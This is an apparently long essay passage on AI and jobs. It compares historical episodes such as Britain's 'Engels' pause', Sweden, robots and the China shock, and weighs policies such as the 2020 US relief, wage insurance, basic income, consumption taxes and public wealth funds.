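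However, today's low rate is weak evidence about 2029. The formula shows that unemployment could rise from about 4% to 16% in two years if jobs became hard enough to find, and the models now in use can do far more than those of 2024. But the record is evidence against the idea that capable AI causes mass unemployment as soon as it arrives. Firms have had time to create new tasks, some workers have had time to move, and governments have had time to act if they chose to.

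The next few years should make it easier to tell who is right. If Amodei is right, the hiring gap should spread from people in their early twenties to those in their thirties and forties, and workers who lose a job in one field should be unable to find work in related fields. In June 2026 the ADP data showed neither change. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations was about 10% higher than when ChatGPT came out.

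## Did earlier technological revolutions bring long bad periods?

People who expect AI to bring bad years often cite the Industrial Revolution, when decades passed before most workers gained much. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) concludes from it that short-run shocks are inevitable, while the eventual outcome depends on institutions. Comparing countries gives a rough test of whether the shocks were inevitable. If adopting the machines had to cause hardship, every country that adopted them should have gone through it. A clear exception would show that at least one country could avoid it, though that country may have had advantages others lacked. Finding no exceptions would be weaker evidence that hardship was necessary than it seems, because nineteenth-century governments had a lot in common, and few of them gave workers much say.

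### Engels' pause

In the two widely used series that Allen (2009) compares, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by 12%. Real wages didn't rise at all from 1800 to 1830. Allen, an economic historian, called this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who published an account of the misery of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

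Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. The new technology made each worker more productive, which in his model has the same effect as adding workers. The extra labour needed machines, houses and cities, and firms couldn't easily make do with less capital per worker. He puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2 in 1810, so if labour became 10% more expensive relative to capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. The shortage therefore raised the profit rate from about 10% to more than 20%.

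Those profits eventually ended the pause. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew from roughly 20% to 40% of national income, their savings grew from about 4% to 8% of national income. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. In Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario, wages also recover once capital catches up.

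Allen goes further and says that wages rising in line with productivity were "not a viable option", because property owners had to get richer before they would save enough. Holding down wages was necessary only if property owners had to do the saving. Taxing landlords to pay for housing and sewers, or borrowing abroad, could have raised investment without it.

Population growth mattered too. When Allen reruns the model without it, wages rise almost in step with output, because Britain no longer has to equip so many extra workers. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone can't have caused the pause.

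Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen replies that his model reproduces the pause without any of them. This is some evidence for his view, since he calibrated the model with income shares from only 1770 and 1860 and it still roughly matches the years in between. However, a model can fit the data while omitting a real cause. If the Corn Laws did hold down living standards, Parliament caused part of the pause and could have ended that part sooner.

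The size of the pause also depends on how historians measure prices. *Standards of living*, by Pamuk and van Zanden, collects the rival estimates. The last row of this table compounds the two periods.

| Period | Output per person | Wages: Lindert and Williamson | Wages: Feinstein | Wages: Allen (builders only) | Wages: Clark (builders only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1830 | +25% | +50% | +14% | +12% | +35% |
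| 1830–1850 | +33% | +30% | +20% | +4% | +13% |
| 1780–1850 | +66% | +95% | +37% | +16% | +53% |

Only Lindert and Williamson's series, from the early 1980s, shows wages growing faster than output over the whole period. Charles Feinstein later built a broader price index that showed prices falling less after the wars than earlier researchers had assumed. Gregory Clark's index shows larger gains for workers, and he argues that they benefited most from the Industrial Revolution. Allen disputes some of Clark's price data and says that even Clark's figures show a pause.

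Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer output data and finds a smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9% and workers' real earnings by 27.1%, and by 1850 the gap had almost closed. Crafts also points out that pay grew slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought, but relative to the prices of everything Britain produced, including ever cheaper cotton for export, it grew by 39.8%, nearly as fast as output per worker. Labour's share of national income therefore hardly changed. Profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landlords.

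On this account, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity grew slowly. Steam power added only about 0.02% a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Crafts concludes that looking to this period for a precedent for AI is misguided.

Crafts seems to have the better data on labour's share, but the distinction between the two kinds of real wage would have mattered little to families at the time. Earnings rose by 27% in 70 years, or about 0.3% a year, so most people would barely have noticed an improvement during their working lives. Still, this was not a dystopian transition. Acemoglu and Johnson take a dark view of the period in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), but they note that employment grew across many industries and that there was no mass unemployment. Most people had work, though it paid badly and was often dangerous.

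### Did other countries have a pause?

Several earlier technological revolutions brought long bad periods. *Real Wages in Germany during the First Phase of Industrialization, 1850-1889* (Pfister, 2018) finds that real wages grew little in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and showed a sustained rise only from the 1880s. *Inequality and the working class in Scandinavia 1800 to 1910* (Bengtsson, 2016) finds that wages trailed GDP in Norway from 1840 to the mid-1870s and in Denmark in the 1850s and 1860s. Across Scandinavia, wages generally grew faster than GDP in the 1880s and 1890s.

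Russia's bad period was longer. *Russian real wages before and after 1917* (Allen and Khaustova, 2019) reports that living standards grew little between 1853 and 1913. They doubled by 1928, which the paper attributes to government policy on exchange rates, prices and employment, but fell back to their pre-war level by 1937. Russian industry's machines were no worse in 1937 than in 1928, so technology can't explain the fall.

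Sweden is the exception. *Economic Growth and the Development of Real Wages* (Ericsson and Molinder, 2020) uses wage reports that local officials sent to the state for estimating building costs. Unskilled helpers' pay grew about as fast as GDP per person until the 1880s, and faster after that. Between 1880 and 1900, Sweden's GDP per person rose from about $2,000 to $3,500 in 2011 dollars, and a helper's wage rose from 1.5 times the cost of a respectable living for a family to almost 2.5 times. When GDP per person rose through the same range elsewhere, the ratio stayed at about 1.5 in London and about 1 in Amsterdam, and wages mostly stagnated in Paris and Antwerp.

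Data on height support the same conclusion. The average height of Swedish conscripts rose throughout the century, while Pamuk and van Zanden report that the average height of English soldiers and Dutch recruits fell during parts of it.

Ericsson and Molinder attribute the rise in real wages to mass emigration to the United States, which made labour scarcer at home, and to the ease with which workers moved between regions and between farm and town. Cheap imported grain wasn't decisive. If money wages had stayed at their 1831 level, a helper could have bought slightly less in 1900 than in 1831.

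Industrial growth in Sweden benefited unskilled workers from the start, but that doesn't mean Britain could have done the same in 1810. Sweden industrialised later, with better machines and with steamships to take surplus workers to America. Emigration would help workers much less against AI, because software can reach the labour market in their new country as quickly as in the old one.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr proposes Belgium and the Netherlands as a natural comparison, because they are neighbours of similar size and Belgium industrialised quickly before 1850 while the Netherlands didn't. If machines held wages down, Dutch workers should have done better than Belgian ones. But in Ericsson and Molinder's comparison, wages grew faster in Antwerp than in Amsterdam. This evidence is weak, because it covers only two cities and Antwerp was more a port than a mill town. Still, it suggests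 that slow wage growth in this period had causes besides machinery.

A lag was therefore common but not universal. It lasted from about two decades in Denmark to six in Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology determines how long the bad period lasts.

### Technology, capital and bargaining power

Workers in particular trades could fare very differently from the average. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Some spinners lost their work, but the abundance of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, and handloom weavers prospered in the last two decades of the century. Then factories adopted the power loom. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, a handloom weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830.

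Most handloom weavers stayed in their trade, but they worked longer hours and got poorer. Economic models predict this kind of mass low pay when the value of labour falls. There were about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820, more than in 1806, because other work was scarce. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years.

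Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain from new technology only if it creates new tasks for people as well as automating old ones, and if workers have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. Early industrial Britain met neither condition. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners could agree with impunity not to hire anyone who had quit a neighbouring mill. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry created many new tasks, more people gained the vote, and unions grew stronger. Acemoglu and Johnson insist that none of this was inevitable, and that both the machines and the harsh factories "were choices".

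The timing only partly fits this argument. Real wages were already growing in the 1830s and 1840s, but most urban working men couldn't vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Allen's model, which leaves out politics, also gets the turning point about right. But his figures show wages growing more slowly than output between 1830 and 1860, at 0.86% a year against 1.12%, and faster only after that, at 1.61% against 1.03%. Capital accumulation could explain why wages started to rise, and political power could help explain why they later rose so fast.

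Sweden also fits the argument poorly, because most working men there couldn't vote before a reform in 1909. Acemoglu and Johnson could fairly reply that workers who could emigrate to the United States had bargaining power without a vote or a union. But in that case their power came from a shortage of labour, and powerful AI would create a surplus.

Crafts also objects that labour's share of income never fell enough to need a political explanation. New tasks also appeared earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge. Lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

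The claim that people chose the direction of technology is the weakest part of the case. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. A mill owner who refused to use power looms would have lost customers to one who used them. Britain could much more plausibly have chosen shorter hours, safer mills, a ban on young children working in them, and relief for the weavers, who repeatedly petitioned Parliament and got little. Most of these reforms came later, and the factories survived them. This supports the distinction between restraint in building a technology and restraint in how a country uses it and shares the gains.

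### Perez's golden ages

The innovation economist Carlota Perez argues that technological revolutions follow a regular cycle in which bad years come before good ones. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since 1771, each lasting about 40 to 60 years. In the first phase, which she calls installation, investors pour money into the new technology, old industries decline and inequality grows. A financial bubble forms and bursts. Societies then build institutions suited to the technology, and a golden age follows in which the gains spread. Her clearest example is mass production, whose installation ended with the crash of 1929. The New Deal, the welfare state and strong unions followed, and then the post-war boom.

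Perez's theory comes closer than any other historical theory to Gawdat's forecast of hell before heaven. But in her account the golden age depends on political decisions, so governments can delay or waste it.

Four completed cycles are also very little evidence. If each technological revolution had a 50% chance of leading to a golden age, all four would do so about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). With a 70% chance, all four would do so 24% of the time, so four successes are consistent with a failure rate of 30%. The evidence is weaker still because the cycles weren't independent. They took place in much the same few countries, and later governments could learn from earlier ones.

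Another problem is that Perez's first golden age begins around 1798, just before the three decades in which Allen finds no growth in real wages. The period was catastrophic for handloom weavers, although cotton manufacturers prospered. The computer revolution, which she dates from 1971, went through crashes in 2000 and 2008 and still has no generally recognised golden age. Her theory allows the turning point to last for decades, which makes it difficult to refute. New institutions did help to end a bad period in the 1930s and 1940s, but that doesn't show that such institutions will appear at a predictable time.

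### Does inequality fall by itself?

Simon Kuznets suggested in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955) that inequality rises in the early stages of industrial growth and falls later. One mechanism he proposed is the movement of workers from farms to factories. Suppose every farm worker earns 1 and every factory worker earns 2. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. In this example it is 0 when everyone farms, rises to about 0.17 when 41% of workers have moved to factories, and falls back to 0 when all of them have moved.

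Nobody's wage falls in this example, and everyone who moves doubles their pay. Inequality can therefore rise without causing a bad period, although the two often went together.

Kuznets also assumed that incomes were more unequal in towns than on farms, which isn't true everywhere. *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* (2026), which draws on 232,000 Swedish tax returns, describes farming as the "severely unequal sector" in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In a country like that, moving people off the land can reduce inequality from the start. Kuznets himself guessed that his paper was about 5% evidence and 95% speculation.

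Kuznets's American data covered 1913 to 1948. Thomas Piketty argues in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) that inequality fell in those years because of the Depression, two world wars and the high taxes that came with them, not because falling inequality is a natural stage of growth. Inequality in the United States has risen again since about 1980, which doesn't fit a single rise and fall. Economists still argue about how large the recent rise is after taxes and benefits, but growth doesn't reliably reduce inequality, at least not soon enough to help the people living through it.

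Pamuk and van Zanden add a more peaceful cause for the late nineteenth century, when wider voting rights in western Europe led to more spending on schools and help for the poor. Reform was slower where parliaments were weak. If war and taxes were the main reasons inequality fell, as Piketty thinks, a forecaster can't assume that a period of AI-driven inequality would end on its own. There is also no historical evidence that it would have to last a set number of years.

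### Robots and Chinese imports

Modern data allow a closer comparison, because two rich countries installed similar industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) compares American local labour markets whose industries had different levels of exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so these are also approximately the total losses, which are far smaller than mass unemployment.

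Germany had many more robots per worker. *German Robots* (2017), by Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues, used a similar method there for 1994 to 2014 and found no loss of total employment. Each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total, but new service jobs made up for them. Workers already in the factories were more likely than others to stay with their employer, often in a different job. Young people bore most of the adjustment, because firms created fewer manufacturing jobs for them to enter. The same pattern has appeared among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI.

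In Germany, robots raised productivity but not average wages, and machine operators with mid-level skills earned less. The researchers suggest that German unions and works councils may have accepted lower pay in return for secure jobs. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and Germany also differed in its exports and vocational training. The comparison shows that the number of robots doesn't determine how many people lose work, but it is less informative about which institution explains the difference.

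Competition from Chinese imports was a bigger shock for American workers. It suddenly made many people's skills less valuable, as a new technology can, and it hit some towns much harder than others. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, finds that the shock levelled off around 2010 but that employment rates and incomes in the most exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Import competition lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and the share working in any job fell by 86% of that amount. Few of the people affected moved away.

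A follow-up, *Places versus People* (2025), finds that the number of jobs in these areas recovered after 2010, but the jobs went mainly to young people and immigrants, often in low-paid services such as retail and care. Few former factory workers moved into them. So a town can recover even if the people who lost their jobs don't, and the adjustment takes about a generation.

The effects of trade also varied from place to place. *The Rise of the East and the Far East* (Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum, 2014) estimates that Germany gained about 442,000 jobs from trade with China and eastern Europe, because it sold so much to these new markets, particularly eastern Europe. German regions that competed with the imports still lost jobs.

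### If machines can do the new jobs too

In each case, people eventually found work that the new machines couldn't do. Spinning machines created work for weavers, railways needed drivers and clerks, and German service firms hired workers while factories automated. Amodei worries that powerful AI would take the new jobs as well, and earlier industrial revolutions offer no precedent for that.

In Allen's model, the British pause in wage growth ended because capital was of little use without workers, so investment in more mills and railways eventually increased demand for labour and raised wages. If AI can replace people in nearly every task, more investment lowers wages instead, as in the bookkeeping example. The British case would then be a misleading guide to how the bad years end, even if it is a fair guide to how they begin. Ricardo raised this possibility in an 1821 letter, writing that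 if machinery could do all the work that labour does, nobody would need labour.

The economist Wassily Leontief offered a less comforting precedent in the early 1980s, when he compared workers to horses. For most of the nineteenth century, railways and growing cities increased the demand for horses, which still carried goods to and from the station. Then engines replaced horses in the remaining work, and further investment in tractors did not restore the demand. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960.

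Earlier revolutions are also a limited guide because AI may spread faster. British mills went from about 2,400 power looms in 1813 to 100,000 in 1833, and steam had its greatest effect on productivity nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Much of the adjustment happened as older workers retired and their children learned other work. If AI spreads within a decade, there won't be time for that. But governments can also act faster now. Parliament did almost nothing for the weavers in 20 years, but in 2020 many governments paid emergency benefits within weeks.

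History is more useful on the question of who gets the gains, because this never depended on the machines alone. Unlike horses, people can vote, own shares and demand pensions, so they needn't become poor when their labour loses value, provided they secure some other claim on what the machines produce. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, argues that workers would need political and bargaining power even if AI created plenty of new tasks. If it didn't, they would need political power more but have less bargaining power to help them get it, since a strike achieves little when the employer no longer needs the strikers.

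## Could policy protect incomes while jobs disappear?

Losing a job makes people poor only if nothing replaces the wage. A country could have mass unemployment without mass poverty if its government gave unemployed people enough money. The United States did this briefly in 2020.

### The United States in 2020

When the pandemic closed much of the economy, US unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2020) reports that interviewers recorded many idle workers as absent from work instead of unemployed, and that counting them would have raised the rate by almost 5 points. That would have put unemployment close to 20%, the top of the range Amodei thought AI could cause.

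The Census Bureau measures poverty in two ways. The official measure counts only cash income before tax, so it leaves out the relief payments, which were technically tax credits. The Supplemental Poverty Measure includes taxes, tax credits and benefits such as food assistance, and subtracts costs such as child care and medical bills. In 2020 the official rate rose to 11.4%, while the supplemental rate fell to 9.1%, the lowest since the estimates began (Fox, 2021, *Supplemental Poverty Measure*).

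| Year | Average unemployment | Supplemental poverty rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| 2020 | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| 2021 | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | 12.4% |

These poverty rates predate a correction made in August 2026. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) lowers the rates for 2019 to 2023 by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points and leaves the trend much the same.

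Government payments explain the fall. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Two Rounds of Stimulus Payments Lifted 11.7 Million People Out of Poverty* (2021) estimates that without those payments, which cost more than $400 billion, the supplemental poverty rate would have been about 3.6 percentage points higher. That would have put it above its 2019 level. By Fox's figures, unemployment benefits kept another 5.5 million people out of poverty. Both estimates assume that people would have behaved the same way without the money.

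Congress added a third round in 2021. GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, puts the cost of all three at $837.5 billion. According to the news site MeriTalk, states also paid roughly $900 billion in unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023, though they would have paid some of that in normal times. Together the two equal about 8% of one year's GDP.

The money arrived quickly. The law authorising the first round took effect on March 27, 2020, and by the end of May the tax agency had sent 160 million payments worth $269 billion, Tax Notes reported. Only about 0.5% of the money went to dead people. People too poor to have to file a tax return were much harder to reach. The agency contacted about 9 million of them in 2020, but in May 2021 a Treasury inspector still found as many as 10 million who might be eligible, GAO notes.

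Unemployment insurance did worse. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid, and states had recovered only about $1.2 billion of it. GAO blames haste, record demand and the four new emergency programmes that states had to run on a system that already had problems.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty Measure That Includes Government Assistance Increased to 12.4% in 2022* (2023) attributes most of the 2022 rise in poverty to the expiry of stimulus payments and expanded tax credits. The number of children in poverty rose by more than 5 million that year. Poverty was higher in 2022, when unemployment was 3.6%, than it had been when unemployment was 8.1%.

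### When the jobs don't come back

Of the 23.1 million Americans out of work in April 2020, 18.1 million were on temporary layoff. The government could borrow to support them because it expected them to be earning and paying taxes again soon. If AI eliminates jobs permanently, the spending has no end date. Suppose a programme costs 5% of GDP a year and the government borrows all of it. If the interest rate equals the growth rate of the economy, the ratio of public debt to GDP rises by 5 percentage points a year, or 50 points in a decade. Faster growth would slow the rise, but a government can't count on it.

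An AI transition would be easier to pay for in one respect. In 2020 the country was producing less than before, whereas powerful AI would presumably make it produce much more, so the goods to support everyone would exist. But the money would be hard to collect, because most governments depend heavily on taxing wages.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out how much a government could still raise from wages as machines take over production. A higher tax rate takes more from each dollar of pay, but it also leads people to work less, so revenue peaks at some rate. In their model the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

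*L* / (1 + *εL*),

where *L* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. Take *ε* as 0.5, purely for illustration. The maximum is then 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and just under 5% when it is 5%. All US taxes together currently raise about 25% of GDP. In this example, no tax on wages could raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%, even at rates near 90%.

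Tax revenue in dollars might still grow if output grew fast enough. But a government whose main tax covers a shrinking share of the economy would be poorly suited to supporting a population that increasingly depends on it.

### Help for people who can still find work

The cheaper proposals assume that most displaced workers will find another job. One is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when the new job pays less than the old one. A US programme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition covered half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age cutoff. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme paid for itself.

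This is strong evidence for wage insurance, but the policy is small. If 1.1 million people a year lost their occupations, as in the McKinsey projection, and each received the full $10,000, it would cost $11 billion a year, less than 0.04% of GDP. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no new job.

Under short-time work, a firm cuts hours instead of staff and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme normally replaces 60% of it, or 67% for parents. It covered nearly 6 million people in April 2020 and cost about €22 billion that year, or 0.6% of GDP. *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2023) found that Italy's scheme saved many jobs, but when the loss of demand lasted, it also kept workers in weak firms and slowed their move to better ones. AI that can do the work permanently is a lasting shock of this kind. Permanent short-time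 work would amount to a shorter working week, which spreads the remaining hours among more people but can't raise what an hour of work is worth.

A third approach makes payments automatic. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send money to everyone when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Congress wouldn't have to notice the problem or agree on its cause before the payments began. They would total 0.7% of GDP in the first year, about $210 billion today.

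The share of adults in work, adjusted for ageing, would be a better trigger than the unemployment rate. The US unemployment rate fell in November 2026 because people left the labour force, so a trigger tied to it would have missed whatever drove them out. Unemployment insurance has a similar gap, because it generally requires a work history and the people who have done worst in AI-exposed occupations are young people whom firms never hired.

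### What a basic income would cost

A basic income goes to everyone, working or not, so it could continue if jobs disappeared for good. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the US poverty line for a person living alone was $16,330 in 2025, and 34.5 million people, or 10.2% of the population, were in poverty. Those figures imply a population of about 338 million. Paying everyone $16,330 a year would cost $5.5 trillion annually, roughly 18% of the US GDP of about $30 trillion. Existing taxes raise 25% of GDP, and governments already spend that money.

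A smaller payment is possible because people who live together share costs. The poverty line for a family of four is $32,970, or about $8,240 per person. Paying everyone $8,240 would cost 9.3% of GDP, but it would leave people who live alone at half the poverty line.

Growth would reduce the share of GDP needed to fund either version. At 10% a year, the low end of what Amodei thinks powerful AI might sustain, GDP would nearly double in seven years, and the larger payment would then cost a little over 9% of GDP. At 2% growth, the same change would take 35 years. The faster AI transforms the economy, the sooner a basic income becomes affordable, but people would also need it sooner.

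Even the larger payment would prevent poverty but would not protect most incomes. Someone who lost a $60,000 salary and received $16,330 would have 73% less income, with the same rent or mortgage to pay.

The largest American trial of a guaranteed income began in late 2020. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to 2,000 others. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients' incomes, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the other group. Their labour-market participation was two percentage points lower, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less. They didn't find better jobs. A companion study found that recipients had less stress and hunger at first, but the improvement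 had faded by the second year.

These results are less discouraging for an AI transition than for anyone who hoped that cash would lead to better careers or lasting gains in health. Recipients kept most of the money, and working slightly less is a problem mainly when the economy needs the work. Korinek and Lockwood similarly argue that when labour has little economic value, requiring people to work for their benefits makes sense only if people overlook some good that work does them or society, such as giving structure to the day. The trial can't show what happens when a whole country receives the payment or when there are few jobs to return to.

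### What to tax and what to own

Korinek and Lockwood mainly recommend taxing consumption. They show that a constant tax on spending is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax, for example, takes a fifth of whatever people spend, whether they earned the money or inherited it, so it reaches people who live off AI shares. It also doesn't discourage saving, because money spent next year is taxed at the same rate as money spent today.

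A consumption tax can leave the poor better off, even though they spend most of what they have, if the revenue funds a basic income. Consumption is about two-thirds of US GDP, so a tax of about 28% on top of existing taxes would pay for the $16,330 basic income if spending didn't fall. Someone who spends $20,000 a year before the tax would pay about $5,500 and come out almost $11,000 ahead. Someone who spends $200,000 would pay about $55,000 and lose nearly $39,000 overall. A person with average spending, about $59,000, would break even.

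This plan's weakness is that it barely taxes unspent fortunes, which their owners can still use to buy newspapers and fund election campaigns. Korinek and Lockwood's model is about living standards. If we also care about who holds power, the case for taxing wealth or large inheritances directly is stronger than the model implies.

The effect of a tax on AI depends on what is taxed. A tax on the tokens (pieces of text) that a chatbot produces for a consumer works like any sales tax. A tax on computing power or robots falls on investment, so it would slow the growth that is supposed to fund income support. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save such taxes for a later stage, in which AI systems own much of the economy and use its output for their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on that capital is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future, assuming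 a human government could still collect it. They make a near-term exception for taxes on machines that replace workers, because these might push inventors towards tools that help workers instead. This stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

Public ownership would give people a claim on AI profits without a new tax each year. A government could buy shares through a sovereign wealth fund, or companies could promise to give away profits above some very high level (a windfall clause). Korinek and Lockwood like shares because they work as insurance, earning a great deal if AI takes over the economy and little if AI disappoints and few people need help.

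Dividends from a public fund would be smaller than one might expect. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers being worth $30 trillion. A fund that owned a tenth of that and paid out 4% annually would give each American about $355 a year. Even if the public owned all of it, the dividend would be about $3,550, less than a quarter of the poverty line. Much of what AI produces would reach other firms and their customers instead of the AI companies, so a fund would need to own a broad share of the economy.

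AI companies have published proposals for protecting incomes. In October 2025 Anthropic listed ideas for different levels of disruption, from retraining grants to taxes on tokens and a national fund with stakes in AI, without endorsing them all. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggested a public wealth fund, a shift from taxing labour to taxing capital, and benefits that expand automatically when displacement rises. Amodei warns other wealthy people that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He says Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

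The companies deserve credit for suggesting taxes they would have to pay. But they also benefit if the public believes that someone has a plan for the people AI displaces, because that weakens the case for slowing down. A public fund invested heavily in AI shares would also make every voter lose money when a regulator stopped a dangerous product. The academic work has a tie to the industry too. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although the company had no input into Korinek and Lockwood's analysis.

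### Would governments act in time?

None of these policies helps if governments adopt them ten years late. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots, but its argument applies equally well to software. Liu divides governance lag, the delay between a technology's spread and an effective public response, into three parts. First, governments are slow to notice the change, because job statistics record whether people have jobs, not which of their tasks machines have taken over. Second, institutions are slow to respond. Third, help is slow to reach the people who need it, while the technology's owners collect their gains early.

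The underlying problem is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and workers depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

The speed of the 2020 response only partly answers the question. Everyone could see that shock, it hit nearly everywhere in the same month, and nobody blamed the unemployed for it. By contrast, four years after ChatGPT came out, economists still disagree about whether AI explains the fall in hiring of young workers. Even obvious job losses don't guarantee that a government will protect incomes. Liu notes that German unemployment rose from under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932. The German government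 cut spending despite this rise.

Still, the Collingridge dilemma is less of a problem for income support than for rules about the technology. A regulator has to know which product will do harm before banning it, but a government can top up low incomes without knowing whether AI, trade or a recession lowered them. It can therefore write the rule years ahead, and if incomes don't fall, the rule costs almost nothing. Liu proposes triggers and automatic funds for this reason, though without evidence that they would work for AI. The 2020 fraud also suggests that governments should build the payment systems before they need them.

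By late 2026, governments had done little of this. No large economy appears to have enacted a national basic income or a tax designed to replace lost revenue from wages. Liu compares the main rules on AI and robots, including the EU's AI Act and China's new standards for humanoid robots, and finds that they don't provide for regular reports on how machines are changing work or timely help for people who lose out.

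Some governments have taken smaller but useful steps. A US law of July 2025 puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% annual growth, that becomes about $2,400 by age 18, a very small start on shared ownership. New York now asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. In late 2025, the Marshall Islands began paying a basic income of about $200 a quarter from a national trust fund.

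Other measures go the opposite way. The US wage insurance programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. The 2025 law that created the children's accounts also lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, while they still owe payroll tax on every employee. Korinek and Lockwood point out that if firms can also deduct interest, generous write-offs can turn the tax on a debt-financed machine into a subsidy.

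The objection therefore accurately describes how governments behave now, but it doesn't show that they can't act earlier. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax all arose in response to large economic shifts, "sometimes belatedly". A similar delay would mean some bad years, and how many would depend on when legislators acted.

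### Would the owners of AI let it happen?

A more serious objection is that redistribution will become politically impossible, partly because countries compete on tax. If one country taxes AI profits heavily, companies can report them in another, so each government has a reason to undercut its neighbours. Corporate tax rates around the world have roughly halved since the mid-1980s. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the agreement's main provisions.

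Tax competition limits taxes on profits much more than taxes on consumption. A company can move its profits to Ireland, but a consumption tax applies where the buyer lives, which is another point in favour of Korinek and Lockwood's plan. The Philippines, for example, has charged foreign digital services a 12% value added tax since 2025. But if AI replaced the country's call-centre workers, most of the profit would go to companies and shareholders abroad, and a tax on local spending couldn't recover it. The objection is therefore close to correct for poorer countries, which would need a share of the taxes other governments collect and have no arrangement for getting one.

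The other part of the objection concerns power within countries. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from the idea that governments and companies invest in people largely because they profit from people's work. A state that lives on income tax needs educated, healthy and reasonably contented taxpayers. If AI does the work, the state can raise revenue without them, and the powerful have less reason to pay for schools or give in to the public's demands.

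The model for this is the "resource curse". A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it doesn't need to bargain with them, and many oil states are both rich and repressive. Drago and Laine fear that AI would have a similar but stronger effect everywhere, because AI, unlike oil, would replace workers. Amodei has the same worry about democracy.

The evidence from oil is less clear than the analogy suggests. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't make them less democratic. Many oil states were already autocracies before they found oil.

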